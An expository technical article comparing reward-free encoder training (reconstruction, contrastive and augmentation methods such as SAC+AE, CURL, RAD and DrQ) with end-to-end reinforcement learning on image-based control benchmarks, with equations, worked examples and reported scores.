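# Reward-free representation learning versus end-to-end reinforcement learning

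## How reward trains an encoder, and the alternatives

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many agents work from images, such as a video game screen or a camera view of a robot. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common size in this research, holds about 21,000 numbers, few of which help the agent choose its next action. The agent's neural network therefore usually starts with an encoder, which turns the image into a short list of numbers called features (50 of them in one widely used design). The agent chooses its actions from these features alone.

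Since deep RL agents first learned to play Atari games from screen images, the standard practice has been end-to-end RL, which trains the encoder and policy together with reward as the only learning signal. The alternative is to train the encoder with a reward-free objective, a loss that depends on observations, and sometimes on actions, but never on reward. Whether such an encoder can match or beat one trained end-to-end is an empirical question, and the answer has changed as end-to-end agents have improved.

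### From reward to the encoder's weights

At each time step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*, takes an action *a* and collects a reward *r*, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that maps features to actions. The agent is trained to maximise the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 so that distant rewards count for less. Most agents for image-based control are actor-critic agents, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes as a pair of networks. The actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates the future reward of an action in a given state.

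The critic learns from the temporal-difference loss, or TD loss, which pulls its estimate towards the reward received plus its own later estimate. With *f* for the encoder (weights ξ) and *Q* for the critic (weights θ), the loss is

$$L(\theta,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_\theta(f_\xi(o_t),a_t)-y_t)^2\big],\qquad y_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q_{\bar\theta}(f_\xi(o_{t+1}),a_{t+1}).$$

The average runs over steps of stored experience, and θ̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic's weights. This is the one-step form of the loss in DrQ-v2, an agent for control from images that Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*. DrQ-v2 itself adds up several rewards before using the critic's estimate for a later step. Suppose the critic's estimate for an action is 38, the step brings a reward of 0.5, and the critic's estimate for the next step is 40. With γ at 0.99, the target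 *y* is 0.5 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.1, so the first estimate is 2.1 below the target and training adjusts the weights to raise it.

The encoder sits inside the critic's estimate, so the same error reaches its weights. Writing *h* for the features and treating the target as a fixed number, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\xi L=\mathbb{E}\Big[2\,(Q_\theta(h_t,a_t)-y_t)\,\frac{\partial Q_\theta}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \xi}\Big],\qquad h_t=f_\xi(o_t).$$

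The size of the error scales the whole update, and the critic's sensitivity to each feature determines that feature's share of the correction. If the critic's output does not currently depend on a feature, that feature gets no correction, however useful it might later become. Where rewards are rare, the critic soon learns to predict about zero everywhere, so the error shrinks to almost nothing and the encoder hardly changes. The encoder is also fitting a target that moves as the critic and the policy change.

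The actor also uses the features, so its loss could train the encoder too, but DrQ-v2 blocks that gradient. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had found in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* that letting the actor's gradient through hurt performance, because the actor's loss contains the critic, and changing the shared encoder also changes the critic. They argued that the critic's gradient is enough, since the critic's estimates contain everything relevant to the task. In this family of agents, end-to-end RL therefore trains the encoder with the TD loss alone.

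### Five training regimes

Reward-free objectives come in a few main types. A reconstruction loss measures the error in reconstructing the input image from its features. A contrastive loss trains the encoder to match an image with its true partner among other images in a batch. A latent prediction loss measures the error in predicting the features of a future observation, rather than its pixels. Researchers can combine any of these with RL in several ways, which differ in which losses train the encoder and when.

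| Regime | Losses that update the encoder | When |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end RL | RL loss only | While the policy learns |
| Auxiliary loss | RL loss plus a weighted reward-free loss | While the policy learns |
| Decoupled online (also "detached") | Reward-free loss only | While the policy learns, on the data the agent collects |
| Pretrained and frozen | Reward-free loss only | Before the policy learns; the weights then stay fixed |
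| Pretrained and fine-tuned | Reward-free loss, then RL loss | Before the policy learns, and again while it learns |

Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, tried all five with one contrastive objective and reported that their decoupled encoder matched or beat end-to-end RL in most environments. For the frozen regime, they trained the encoder on recorded demonstrations. For fine-tuning, they trained it on 100,000 steps gathered with a random policy, then continued training it with RL. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the comparison beyond image-based control, comparing end-to-end training with frozen and fine-tuned encoders for agents that must track hidden parts of their surroundings.

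A decoupled encoder can still learn from reward. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, an agent whose encoder is not trained on the critic's loss but learns to predict the next reward, the next features and the end of the episode. Echchahed and Castro list coupled versus decoupled and reward-based versus reward-free as separate choices. The label "end-to-end" can also mislead. In 2019 Yarats and colleagues applied it to an agent with a reconstruction loss because all its parts trained at once, but that agent belongs in the auxiliary-loss row of the table.

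### The gap between pixels and state

The main reason to doubt that reward trains an image encoder well comes from agents that don't need one. In simulation, researchers can give an agent the true positions and velocities of its joints and compare its results with those of an agent that learns from pixels.

The usual testbed is DeepMind Control, a set of simulated bodies that ranges from a pole on a cart to a humanoid. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced it with a standard reward structure, so that scores would be easy to read and average. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum score is 1,000. A perfect score is usually unattainable, but *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the software, describes scores below 800 as clearly sub-optimal.

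Yarats and colleagues ran soft actor-critic (SAC) on six of these tasks in 2019. SAC learns from a store of past experience, the replay buffer, and adds a bonus for keeping actions random so that the agent explores. Four of the six results follow, each a mean over ten runs.

| Task | Training episodes | SAC from pixels | SAC from true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 1,000 | 33 | 974 |
| reacher-easy | 2,500 | 121 | 953 |
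| cheetah-run | 3,000 | 366 | 836 |
| finger-spin | 1,000 | 645 | 945 |

On walker-walk, where a two-legged body has to walk forward, the agent given the true state came close to the maximum score, while the agent given images learned almost nothing. Yarats and colleagues concluded that a scarce reward signal is an inefficient way to fit a large encoder.

The table does not isolate reward as the cause, though that reading is plausible. An agent that learns faster also collects better data, which widens the gap. In a separate test, the same researchers trained a state-based and an image-based agent on a fixed set of experience that an image-based agent had gathered. The image-based agent did better, with the help of a reconstruction loss. A large encoder may also overfit a small amount of data, or the network may train badly for reasons that have little to do with the source of its training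 signal. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, attributed the problem to overfitting. They also objected that auxiliary objectives have no connection to the task, so they are not guaranteed to produce the features a policy needs.

The gap between scores from state and from pixels has since closed on easy tasks but remains wide on hard ones. Fujimoto and colleagues ran MR.Q on 28 DeepMind Control tasks and reported a mean score of 835 from state and 602 from pixels. The two scores were 978 and 970 on walker-walk, but 916 and 77 on dog-walk, which uses a four-legged body with many joints, and 868 and 7 on humanoid-stand. Because MR.Q's encoder gets no gradient from the critic's loss, end-to-end training cannot fully explain the remaining gap. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) leaves out simple tasks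 such as cartpole-balance as saturated, and raises the pixel score on dog-run from MR.Q's 60 to 118, still far below the 569 that MR.Q scores from state.

### Common components, benchmarks and algorithms

Three devices recur in almost every experiment in this field, whichever regime it tests.

Frame stacking lets the agent infer motion. One image of a swinging pole shows where the pole is, but not which way it is moving. Agents for DeepMind Control therefore usually take the last three images, stacked into a single input, and Atari agents usually take the last four.

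Random shift is the most common form of image augmentation, the practice of making small random changes to training images. The program pads each 84 by 84 image by 4 pixels on every side, repeating the edge pixels, then cuts out a random 84 by 84 window, which moves the picture by up to 4 pixels in each direction. Kostrikov and colleagues redrew the shift every time an image came out of the replay buffer, so the critic rarely received the same input twice and had to give shifted copies similar values. The shift uses no reward, but an agent that uses it still counts as end-to-end because the shift adds no new loss.

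It is less clear why randomly shifting the images helps so much, since the camera in DeepMind Control follows the body and shifted views are rare. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) tested this on cheetah-run with DrQ-v2. The agent made no consistent progress without shifts, but switching them off after the first 500,000 steps slightly improved its score. This result, from a single task, suggests that the shifts mainly stabilize early TD learning.

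A momentum encoder is a second copy of the encoder whose weights trail behind the first. If θ now stands for the encoder's weights and θ̄ for the copy's, each update sets

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\bar\theta+\tau\,\theta,$$

with τ typically about 0.01. At that rate the copy still carries about 37 percent of its old weights after 100 updates. Its purpose is to supply slow-moving targets. The critic's copy in the TD loss works on the same principle, and many reward-free objectives compare the encoder's features with those of a momentum encoder, so that the encoder is not chasing a target that jumps with each of its own updates.

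Besides DeepMind Control, three benchmarks appear often. Atari 100k tests learning from little data. *UniZero* (2024) describes it as 26 games with 100,000 agent steps each, or 400,000 screen frames, which is a little under two hours of play. Researchers usually rescale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. DeepMind Lab places the agent in three-dimensional mazes with a first-person view, so most of the surroundings are out of sight at any moment. Robomimic provides simulated robot-arm tasks, such as lifting a cube, and recorded demonstrations to learn from, many of them by human operators.

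Rainbow combines several refinements of the deep Q-network, an agent for games with a fixed list of possible actions. The deep Q-network has a critic but no separate actor, and it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from fresh experience and limits how far each update can move the policy from the one that gathered the data.

### What counts as outperforming

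A claim that one encoder outperforms another can refer to final score, sample efficiency, compute use or transfer, and encoders may rank differently on each.

Sample efficiency means how few environment steps an agent needs to reach a given score. Ranking agents by it can reverse their ranking by final score. Kostrikov and colleagues report that on cheetah-run, their image-based agent DrQ scored 344 to state-based SAC's 228 after 100,000 steps, but 660 to SAC's 772 after 500,000. Papers also count steps differently. Agents often repeat each action two or more times, so the 500,000 time steps that Fujimoto and colleagues report for DeepMind Control correspond to a million simulator steps.

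Methods with similar scores and sample efficiency can differ in how much computation they need. Yarats and colleagues found that DrQ-v2 roughly matched DreamerV2, an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment, on both measures but trained about four times faster in wall-clock time. An auxiliary loss adds computation to every update, while freezing the encoder reduces it because training no longer has to pass gradients through the image layers.

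An encoder transfers if it is useful on tasks other than the one it was trained for. The case for reward-free training is clearest here, because reward can narrow features to a single task, as Stooke and colleagues point out. A reward-free encoder could therefore perform slightly worse on each task than an encoder trained on that task's reward, and still be the better choice for someone with twenty tasks to learn in the same environment.

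Any verdict also depends on which data are counted. In the comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues, SLAC, a model-based agent, scored 391 on cheetah-run at a nominal 100,000 steps, ahead of DrQ's 344. But SLAC had also taken 100,000 exploration steps that were left out of the count, so it had used about twice the data. Pretraining raises the same problem on a larger scale. It is fair to leave out recordings that already exist, such as old robot logs, but data collected for the purpose belong in the total. Reward can also influence the encoder through its training data. Stooke and colleagues took their demonstrations from partly trained RL agents, so reward had affected what the encoder saw even though it wasn't part of the encoder's loss. The number of pretraining runs matters too. *Particle Belief Representations* starts all the policy runs for a given encoder and objective from a single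 pretrained copy, which isolates the variation due to policy learning but doesn't show how much results vary between pretraining runs.

The strength of the end-to-end baseline probably makes the most difference. Kostrikov and colleagues trained SAC from pixels with randomly shifted images and averaged the critic's estimates over shifted copies. Their agent scored 921 on walker-walk after 500,000 steps, compared with 964 from state. The 2019 version of SAC had scored 33 after twice as many steps, and neither agent used a reward-free loss. A method that beat the 2019 version may therefore only have compensated for the lack of augmentation.

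The baseline has kept improving. In *V-Simba*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept SAC with random shifts but rebuilt the network, with more normalisation, limits on the growth of the weights, and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns. Over 29 tasks, this agent matched or beat several methods that add latent prediction or other objectives, including MR.Q. It also took 4.8 hours per million DeepMind Control steps, compared with 5.4 for DrQ-v2. The comparison of scores is limited because Kim and colleagues took many of the rival scores from earlier papers and ran their own agent only five times per task. On the seven tasks with the hardest bodies to control, V-Simba was level with MR.Q, and both scored well below agents that learn from state.

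## Reconstruction losses and the role of the reward gradient

Reconstruction is the most direct way to train an encoder without reward. The encoder has to produce features from which a second network, the decoder, can redraw the image, and the two networks together form an autoencoder. With *f* for the encoder (weights ξ), as before, and *g* for the decoder (weights ψ), the loss is

$$L_{\text{AE}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert o-g_\psi(f_\xi(o))\rVert^2\big].$$

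The double bars stand for the squared error summed over every colour value of every pixel. Because there are far fewer features than pixels, the network cannot just copy its input. Yarats and colleagues' 2019 agent compresses a stack of three colour frames, or 63,504 numbers, into 50 features. Each stack yields 63,504 errors to learn from, compared with one reward per step in the environment. Reconstruction therefore trains the encoder from the first image on, even if the agent has not yet earned any reward.

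### Adding noise to the features

Many agents use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which makes the features random. For each feature the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program draws the feature's value from the bell curve that these two numbers define. The loss adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for features that depart from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Kingma and Welling worked out this penalty for the Gaussian case in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). With a weight β on the penalty, the loss becomes

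$$L_{\beta\text{-VAE}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert o-g_\psi(h)\rVert^2+\beta\sum_i\tfrac12\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\big)\Big],\qquad h=\mu_\xi(o)+\sigma_\xi(o)\odot\epsilon,$$

where ε is fresh random noise for each image and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The original VAE has β = 1, and a model with an adjustable weight is called a β-VAE.

A feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image incurs no penalty but carries no information. If the mean for some image is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the penalty is 0.82. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 makes the feature more precise and raises the penalty to 2.31. A larger β gives the penalty more weight, so the features become noisier. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats each feature as a noisy channel and the penalty as an upper limit on how much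 information can pass through it.

Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019), in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, point out that a VAE amounts to an ordinary autoencoder with noise added to the decoder's input. They argue that this noise smooths the decoder, so that small changes in the features produce small changes in the image. But the same noise can be a problem for an agent that has to learn values from those features.

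### Agents trained in two steps

Early agents trained an autoencoder first and then learned a policy on its features, with no gradient from the RL loss reaching the encoder. Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, did this in a small grid world that the agent saw as noisy 30-by-30-pixel images. Their encoder reduced each image to two features. Every few episodes they retrained it on all the images collected so far, re-encoded the stored experience and recomputed the value estimates, because the old estimates no longer fitted the new features. The best policy came within half a step of the shortest path. It did nearly as well when the images came from a camera pointed at a computer monitor.

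Lange and Riedmiller also measured how usable the features were. They divided the grid world into 36 tiles and trained a small network to predict the agent's tile from the two features. With the encoder frozen, the network misclassified 19.90% of test images. When they also trained the encoder on the classification error, the error rate fell to 0.54%. Reconstruction had arranged the positions in roughly the right order, and training on the tile labels made them much easier to tell apart. Correct labels carry far more information than reward, so this result probably overstates how much a critic's gradient could help.

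Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, applied the two-step approach to a real robot arm. The robot first attempted each task with a controller that did not use vision, and collected about 5,000 images. They trained an autoencoder on these images. Its features are the image coordinates of the points where each filter in the last layer responds most strongly. The loss combined the error in reconstructing a small greyscale copy of the image with a penalty on abrupt changes in the speed of those points. The robot then learned a controller on the frozen features. It pushed a Lego block to within 0.9 cm of its target on average, compared with 4.6 cm without vision, and scooped a bag of rice into a bowl in nine of ten attempts, compared with none without vision.

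Lower reconstruction error did not mean better control in these experiments. A more conventional autoencoder reached a validation error of 5.29, against 6.01 for Finn and colleagues' preferred design, but its features never produced a stable controller. Their own encoder also failed until they discarded features that were unreliable in images of the goal. Some of those features tracked changes in lighting, information that helps to reconstruct an image but not to move a block.

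Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a VAE by reconstruction, without reward, on 10,000 episodes of random driving in a car-racing game. A small controller that used only the VAE's 32 features scored 632, about the same as earlier end-to-end RL agents, which scored 591 to 652. Adding prediction brought a larger gain: an 867-parameter controller that also used the internal state of a network trained to predict the next features scored 906, above the 900 needed to solve the task. Random driving covered enough of the track to train a usable encoder, but Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder environments to require repeated rounds of data collection.

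### What pixel error ignores

A reconstruction loss weighs each part of the image by the number of pixels it covers and how strongly they differ from their surroundings, regardless of its relevance to the task. In an 84 by 84 pixel greyscale image of a 2 by 2 pixel white ball on a black background, the ball covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels, or about 0.06%. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a decoder that leaves out the ball makes a total squared error of 4. It would make the same total error if it drew the ball but got every pixel's brightness wrong by 1/42, or about 6 of 255 grey levels, which a person would hardly notice.

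Drawing the ball in the wrong place is worse than leaving it out. If the drawn ball doesn't overlap the real one, four pixels are wrongly black and four wrongly white, so the error is 8. Encoding the ball's position only roughly therefore reduces the error little or not at all, and the decoder achieves a lower error by omitting the ball or blurring it. Yet in a game such as Pong, the ball's position may be the most important information in the image.

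Burgess and colleagues observed this kind of ordering directly. They trained a model to redraw white shapes on a black background and gradually raised the amount of information it could pass to the decoder, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats, the model used all its capacity for position. It began to encode size at about 6 nats, and shape and rotation later. Position came first because drawing a shape a few pixels off target greatly increases pixel error. This ordering helps in control tasks where a large body moves across the frame, but much less in tasks where a few pixels determine the reward.

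Ha and Schmidhuber's VAE had this problem. It reproduced irrelevant brick patterns on the walls in a scene from the game Doom, but in the racing game it failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for the score. They suggested training the VAE together with a network that predicts reward, but noted that the features might then no longer be useful for a new task.

Results from Atari fit the small-object argument only loosely. In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) pretrained encoders on images from a random policy and then fine-tuned them with RL. They called pretraining with a VAE mostly harmful. Final scores were 51% of the from-scratch baseline in BeamRider, 62% in Breakout and 82% in Qbert. VAE pretraining made little difference in Pong and Seaquest and helped slightly in Space Invaders. Pong and Breakout both have a small ball, but only Breakout suffered.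 Encoders pretrained instead to identify the action taken between two images reached 96% to 102% of the baseline score in all six games. The harm therefore seems to come from the reconstruction loss more than from pretraining itself, but the small ball explains at most part of it.

The argument also depends on capacity. An autoencoder with enough features to reconstruct the image perfectly must encode the ball. When features are scarce, the critic's gradient could help the encoder represent objects that contribute little to pixel error, because an object that changes the expected reward causes a large TD error whatever its size. But by the chain rule, that gradient cannot strengthen a feature that the critic doesn't yet use. Training an encoder on both losses might therefore work better than training it on either alone.

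### Reconstruction with and without the critic's gradient

Yarats and colleagues tested this combination on their six DeepMind Control tasks, starting without shared gradients. A β-VAE learned from images gathered by a random policy, and SAC then trained on its features for *N* steps while the encoder stayed fixed. Next, the VAE learned from images gathered by the improved policy, and the cycle repeated. With *N* set to infinity, the encoder never changed after pretraining. With *N* set to 1, the VAE was updated after every policy update, so this agent belongs to the decoupled online regime.

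Scores rose as the updates became more frequent, probably because the benefit of fresh data outweighed the disruption to the critic, whose inputs change with every update to the encoder. Fresh data would help because a walker that moves at random falls over, so its images show little of what walking looks like. But even at *N* = 1 the agent scored lower than SAC trained on the true state. Yarats and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the encoder never being optimised for the task.

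Starting from the agent with *N* = 1, they then let the gradients of the actor, the critic and the VAE all reach the encoder, and tuned β for the best result. Training became unstable, and the agent did worse than the version whose encoder received no gradient from the actor or critic.

Lowering β reduced the noise in the features, made training more stable and raised scores. A plausible reason is that the critic receives different features for the same image each time, while its target is noisy too. Noise alone cannot explain the failure, because the decoupled agent had also learned from randomly drawn features. The actor's gradient also disturbs the critic through the shared encoder, and blocking that gradient then improved results considerably.

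The resulting agent, SAC+AE, removes the noise completely. It replaces the VAE with the regularized autoencoder of Ghosh and colleagues, whose loss is

$$L_{\text{RAE}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert o-g_\psi(h)\rVert^2+\lambda_h\lVert h\rVert^2\big]+\lambda_\psi\lVert\psi\rVert^2,\qquad h=f_\xi(o).$$

The two penalties replace the smoothing that the noise provided by keeping the features and the decoder's weights small. They work best together, since otherwise an encoder could shrink its features tenfold while the decoder compensated with weights ten times as large. Yarats and colleagues keep both penalties light, setting λ_h to 10⁻⁶ and λ_ψ to 10⁻⁷.

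In each round of training, the reconstruction loss updates the encoder and decoder, and the TD loss updates the encoder and critic. The actor uses the same image layers, but its loss does not update them. Blocking the actor's updates slowed the flow of information to the encoder, so Yarats and colleagues also made the image layers in the critic's slow-moving copy follow the encoder more closely, with τ at 0.05 for those layers and 0.01 for the rest.

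| Agent | Encoder | Losses that update the encoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | β-VAE | VAE loss | Better with frequent updates, but below SAC from state |
| Full joint training | β-VAE | VAE, critic and actor losses | Unstable, and below alternating training at *N* = 1 |
| Joint training, actor blocked | β-VAE | VAE and critic losses | Considerably better than full joint training |
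| SAC+AE | Regularized autoencoder | Reconstruction and critic losses | Level with PlaNet and SLAC |

PlaNet learns a predictive model of its environment and chooses actions by searching through that model, while SLAC trains SAC on top of such a model. On walker-walk they scored 949 and 864 respectively after 1,000 episodes, far above SAC from pixels. SAC+AE matched both agents across the six tasks without learning a predictive model. Changing the number and width of its image layers made little difference. The number of times it repeated each action mattered more. On the task of catching a ball in a cup, SAC+AE did significantly better with one or two repeats than with the four used in the main comparison. Small differences in score between these agents are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

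The experiments support the view that reconstruction helps most when the critic's gradient is also present, but they do not fully isolate that gradient's effect. Moving from alternating training to SAC+AE both adds the critic's gradient and removes the noise from the features. Yarats and colleagues did not separate these changes by testing a noise-free autoencoder updated at every step without the critic's gradient. Such an agent might have closed part of the gap between alternating training and SAC+AE.

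Another of their tests suggests that the number of errors the decoder produces matters. They replaced the image as the decoder's target with the body's true positions and velocities, which SAC learns well from when it receives them directly. This auxiliary loss helped less than they expected, and it hurt on the ball-in-cup task. They argue that so few numbers cannot supply enough error to train a large image encoder. If they are right, reconstructing images helps partly because it provides more training signal, and not only because of the information the features learn to encode.

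### Transfer, probes and distractors

Features learned by reconstructing whole images might also help with tasks that have other rewards. To test this, Yarats and colleagues trained SAC+AE on walker-walk, then copied its encoder into new SAC agents that had to learn to stand or run. These agents used no reconstruction loss, yet they learned much better than SAC agents that started from scratch.

This is good evidence that the encoder was reusable, but weaker evidence that reconstruction made it so. The reward for walking had also helped train the encoder, and the three tasks share the same body and view. An agent that can walk has already learned to stay upright. The comparison lacks an encoder trained on walking by reconstruction alone. It is also unclear whether the copied encoder stayed frozen, because Yarats and colleagues say that the transfer needed no further fine-tuning, but also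 that the new agents propagated the critic's gradient.

They also fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums trained to predict a known quantity from frozen features. On cheetah-run, where a two-legged body has to run fast, the true state consists of 8 positions and 9 velocities. Probes recovered these values closely from the features of SAC+AE, and much less accurately from those of SAC trained on reward alone. Part of this gap may exist because the reward-only agent ran poorly. The probes also measure only whether information is present in the features, not whether it helps the agent. The disappointing result with the true state as the decoder's target is a reason not to assume that it does.

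The distractor test addressed the worry that reconstruction makes the encoder use its features to encode irrelevant scenery. Yarats and colleagues replaced the static background with coloured balls that bounced off one another and off the edges of the frame. PlaNet and SLAC did drastically worse, while SAC+AE still performed well. Yarats and colleagues attributed the gap to PlaNet and SLAC having to predict the balls' motion, which a single-frame autoencoder like SAC+AE's does not have to do.

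Other differences between the agents could contribute. PlaNet, for example, has no critic whose gradient could shift its features back towards the body. The test did not include SAC+AE without that gradient, so it cannot show whether reconstruction alone is robust to distractors or whether SAC+AE also needed the critic's gradient. A few plain balls are also a milder disturbance than real video.

SAC+AE reconstructs only the current stack of frames, so its encoder doesn't have to represent what will happen next. Earlier work by Finn and colleagues had given some reason to think that a loss across time would help. When they dropped their penalty on abrupt changes in speed, the robot's average error on the Lego task rose from 0.9 to 5.1 cm, though reconstruction error hardly changed. Stooke and colleagues later tested a VAE with a time delay between input and target, and the Dreamer agents combine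 reconstruction with a predictive model.

The agents in the 2019 experiments also did not use image augmentation, which soon made SAC a far stronger baseline without a decoder. SAC+AE had shown that reconstruction could greatly improve a weak end-to-end agent, but not whether it could improve a strong one. Li and colleagues later studied that question by training autoencoders on augmented images.

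## Contrastive auxiliary losses and the image-augmentation control

Early deep RL agents also used auxiliary losses other than reconstruction. UNREAL (Jaderberg and colleagues, 2016) learned to predict its next reward and trained on extra tasks alongside the main one. One of these, pixel control, taught it which actions would most change the pixels in each part of the screen. In the same year, Shelhamer and colleagues trained Atari agents to spot a frame that did not belong in a short sequence, or to identify the actions taken between frames. On Pong, each loss they compared worked at least as well alongside RL as in pretraining, and identifying actions helped only alongside RL. In 2018, van den Oord and colleagues added a contrastive loss with contrastive predictive coding (CPC), in which a network summarises past frames and learns to pick the features of the true future from a set of candidates.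 In *CURL* (2020), Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel called CPC's results in RL mixed, with marginal gains in a few DeepMind Lab environments.

### How CURL trains the encoder

Srinivas and colleagues' own agent, CURL, doesn't predict the future. Its contrastive loss trains the encoder to recognise two crops of the same frame stack. Each update has five steps:

1. The program draws a batch of frame stacks from the replay buffer, 512 of them on DeepMind Control and 32 on Atari.
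2. It crops every stack twice at random. On DeepMind Control, it cuts two 84 by 84 windows out of images of 100 by 100 pixels. A window has the same position in all frames of a stack, so the crop does not disturb the motion between frames.
3. The agent's own encoder turns one crop into features *q*, known as the query. A momentum encoder turns the other crop into features *k*, known as the key, and no gradient passes through it.
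4. The program scores each query against every key in the batch. The score is *q*ᵀ*Wk*, where *W* is a learned matrix that holds one weight for each pair of query and key features.
5. The loss compares the score of the true pair with the scores of all the others.

This loss, InfoNCE, comes from CPC. For the *i*-th query in a batch of *N* it is

$$L_i=-\ln\frac{\exp(q_i^\top W k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(q_i^\top W k_j)}.$$

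The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right key. Suppose the batch holds three stacks, and the true pair scores 2 while the other two keys score 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the right key gets a probability of 7.39/9.39, or 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. If all three keys score the same, the network does no better than chance, with a probability of one third and a loss of 1.10. With 512 stacks, equal scores give a loss of 6.24.

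InfoNCE penalises representation collapse without a decoder, because an encoder that gave the same features for every input could do no better than chance at picking the right key. The loss also does not depend directly on how many pixels an object covers. A background that looks the same in every image does not help to pick out the right key, so representing it does not lower the loss. But if the position of a large body is enough to tell the stacks in a batch apart, also representing a small object lowers the loss little further.

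CURL trains its encoder on the InfoNCE and TD losses together, so it counts as an agent with an auxiliary loss. Srinivas and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight on DeepMind Control and in 22 of 26 Atari games, and reduced the weight of the contrastive loss to 0.05 in the other four. On cheetah-run, both the momentum encoder and the matrix *W* worked better than simpler alternatives. Comparing whole frame stacks worked better than comparing single frames on most tasks, except reaching for a target and catching a ball in a cup. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that single images are enough for these two tasks, while walking and running also require information about motion.

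### CURL's scores

On the six DeepMind Control tasks from the SAC+AE experiments, CURL's median score after 100,000 simulator steps was 1.9 times Dreamer's. After 500,000 steps, CURL had the highest score of any image-based agent in the comparison on five of the six tasks, and on those five it came within 50 points of SAC trained on the true state. On the sixth, cheetah-run, it scored 518, compared with 640 for SLAC and 795 for SAC trained on the true state.

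The gains on Atari 100k were smaller. Srinivas and colleagues added the contrastive loss to Efficient Rainbow, a version of Rainbow tuned to learn from little data. Over 20 runs per game, CURL's median human-normalized score was 17.5%, compared with 16.1% for Efficient Rainbow alone. CURL scored higher than Efficient Rainbow in 19 of the 26 games.

That small lead disappeared in a re-evaluation. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that CURL's scores came from a non-standard protocol, similar to reporting an agent's best evaluation instead of its final one. When they evaluated Efficient Rainbow the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. They also ran each agent 100 times under a standard protocol, and the results strongly favoured Efficient Rainbow. A table of re-run scores in *BarlowRL*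 (Cagatan and Akgun, 2023) gives medians of 9.2% for CURL and 18.9% for Efficient Rainbow. CURL's contrastive loss therefore probably lowered its scores on Atari.

### Augmentation without the contrastive loss

CURL's gains on DeepMind Control could come from either the contrastive loss or the cropping, because the agent uses cropped images for both the contrastive loss and the RL loss. Without the contrastive loss, CURL is SAC trained on cropped images.

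In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), including all three of CURL's authors, tested such an agent, called RAD. It leaves the RL algorithm unchanged and adds no loss. The table compares each team's reported scores for its own agent, averaged over ten runs, with those of SAC trained on the true state.

| Task | CURL, 100k steps | RAD, 100k | SAC from state, 100k | CURL, 500k | RAD, 500k | SAC from state, 500k |
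|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| finger-spin | 767 | 856 | 811 | 926 | 947 | 923 |
| cartpole-swingup | 582 | 828 | 835 | 841 | 863 | 848 |
| reacher-easy | 538 | 826 | 746 | 929 | 955 | 923 |
| cheetah-run | 299 | 447 | 616 | 518 | 728 | 795 |
| walker-walk | 403 | 504 | 891 | 902 | 918 | 948 |
| ball-in-cup catch | 769 | 840 | 746 | 959 | 974 | 974 |

RAD scored higher than CURL on every task after both 100,000 and 500,000 steps. At 500,000 steps its lead was under 30 points on all tasks except cheetah-run, where it was 210. The differences at 100,000 steps were larger, but so was the variation between runs, with a standard deviation of 219 for RAD on reacher-easy. The agents also differ in image augmentation, not only in the contrastive loss. CURL crops its images, while RAD on five of the six tasks places the whole image at a random position inside a larger black frame.

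Laskin and colleagues chose this random translation after examining why cropping works. A crop hides the edges of an image and also moves what remains. When they tested the two effects separately, the benefit came from moving the image, and hiding the edges did little. In some cases, a frame only two pixels larger than the image was enough. They also mapped where the encoder's last image layer responded most strongly on walker-walk. Without augmentation, the response was concentrated on the forward knee, but with random crops or translation it followed whole edges of the body. Training on varied images with the same reward-based loss had therefore produced a broader set of features.

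Kostrikov and colleagues independently reached a similar result with DrQ, an agent that combines random shifts with averaged critic estimates. On cheetah-run, DrQ scored higher than CURL at both stages. They also reported that their method made a deep Q-network much more data-efficient on Atari 100k.

These comparisons do not firmly establish that RAD and DrQ are better than CURL. Agarwal and colleagues compared nine image-based agents, including these three, on the same six tasks and found that the uncertainty ranges of most agents' mean scores overlapped heavily. But the case for CURL depended on its contrastive loss improving on augmentation alone, and neither comparison showed such an improvement.

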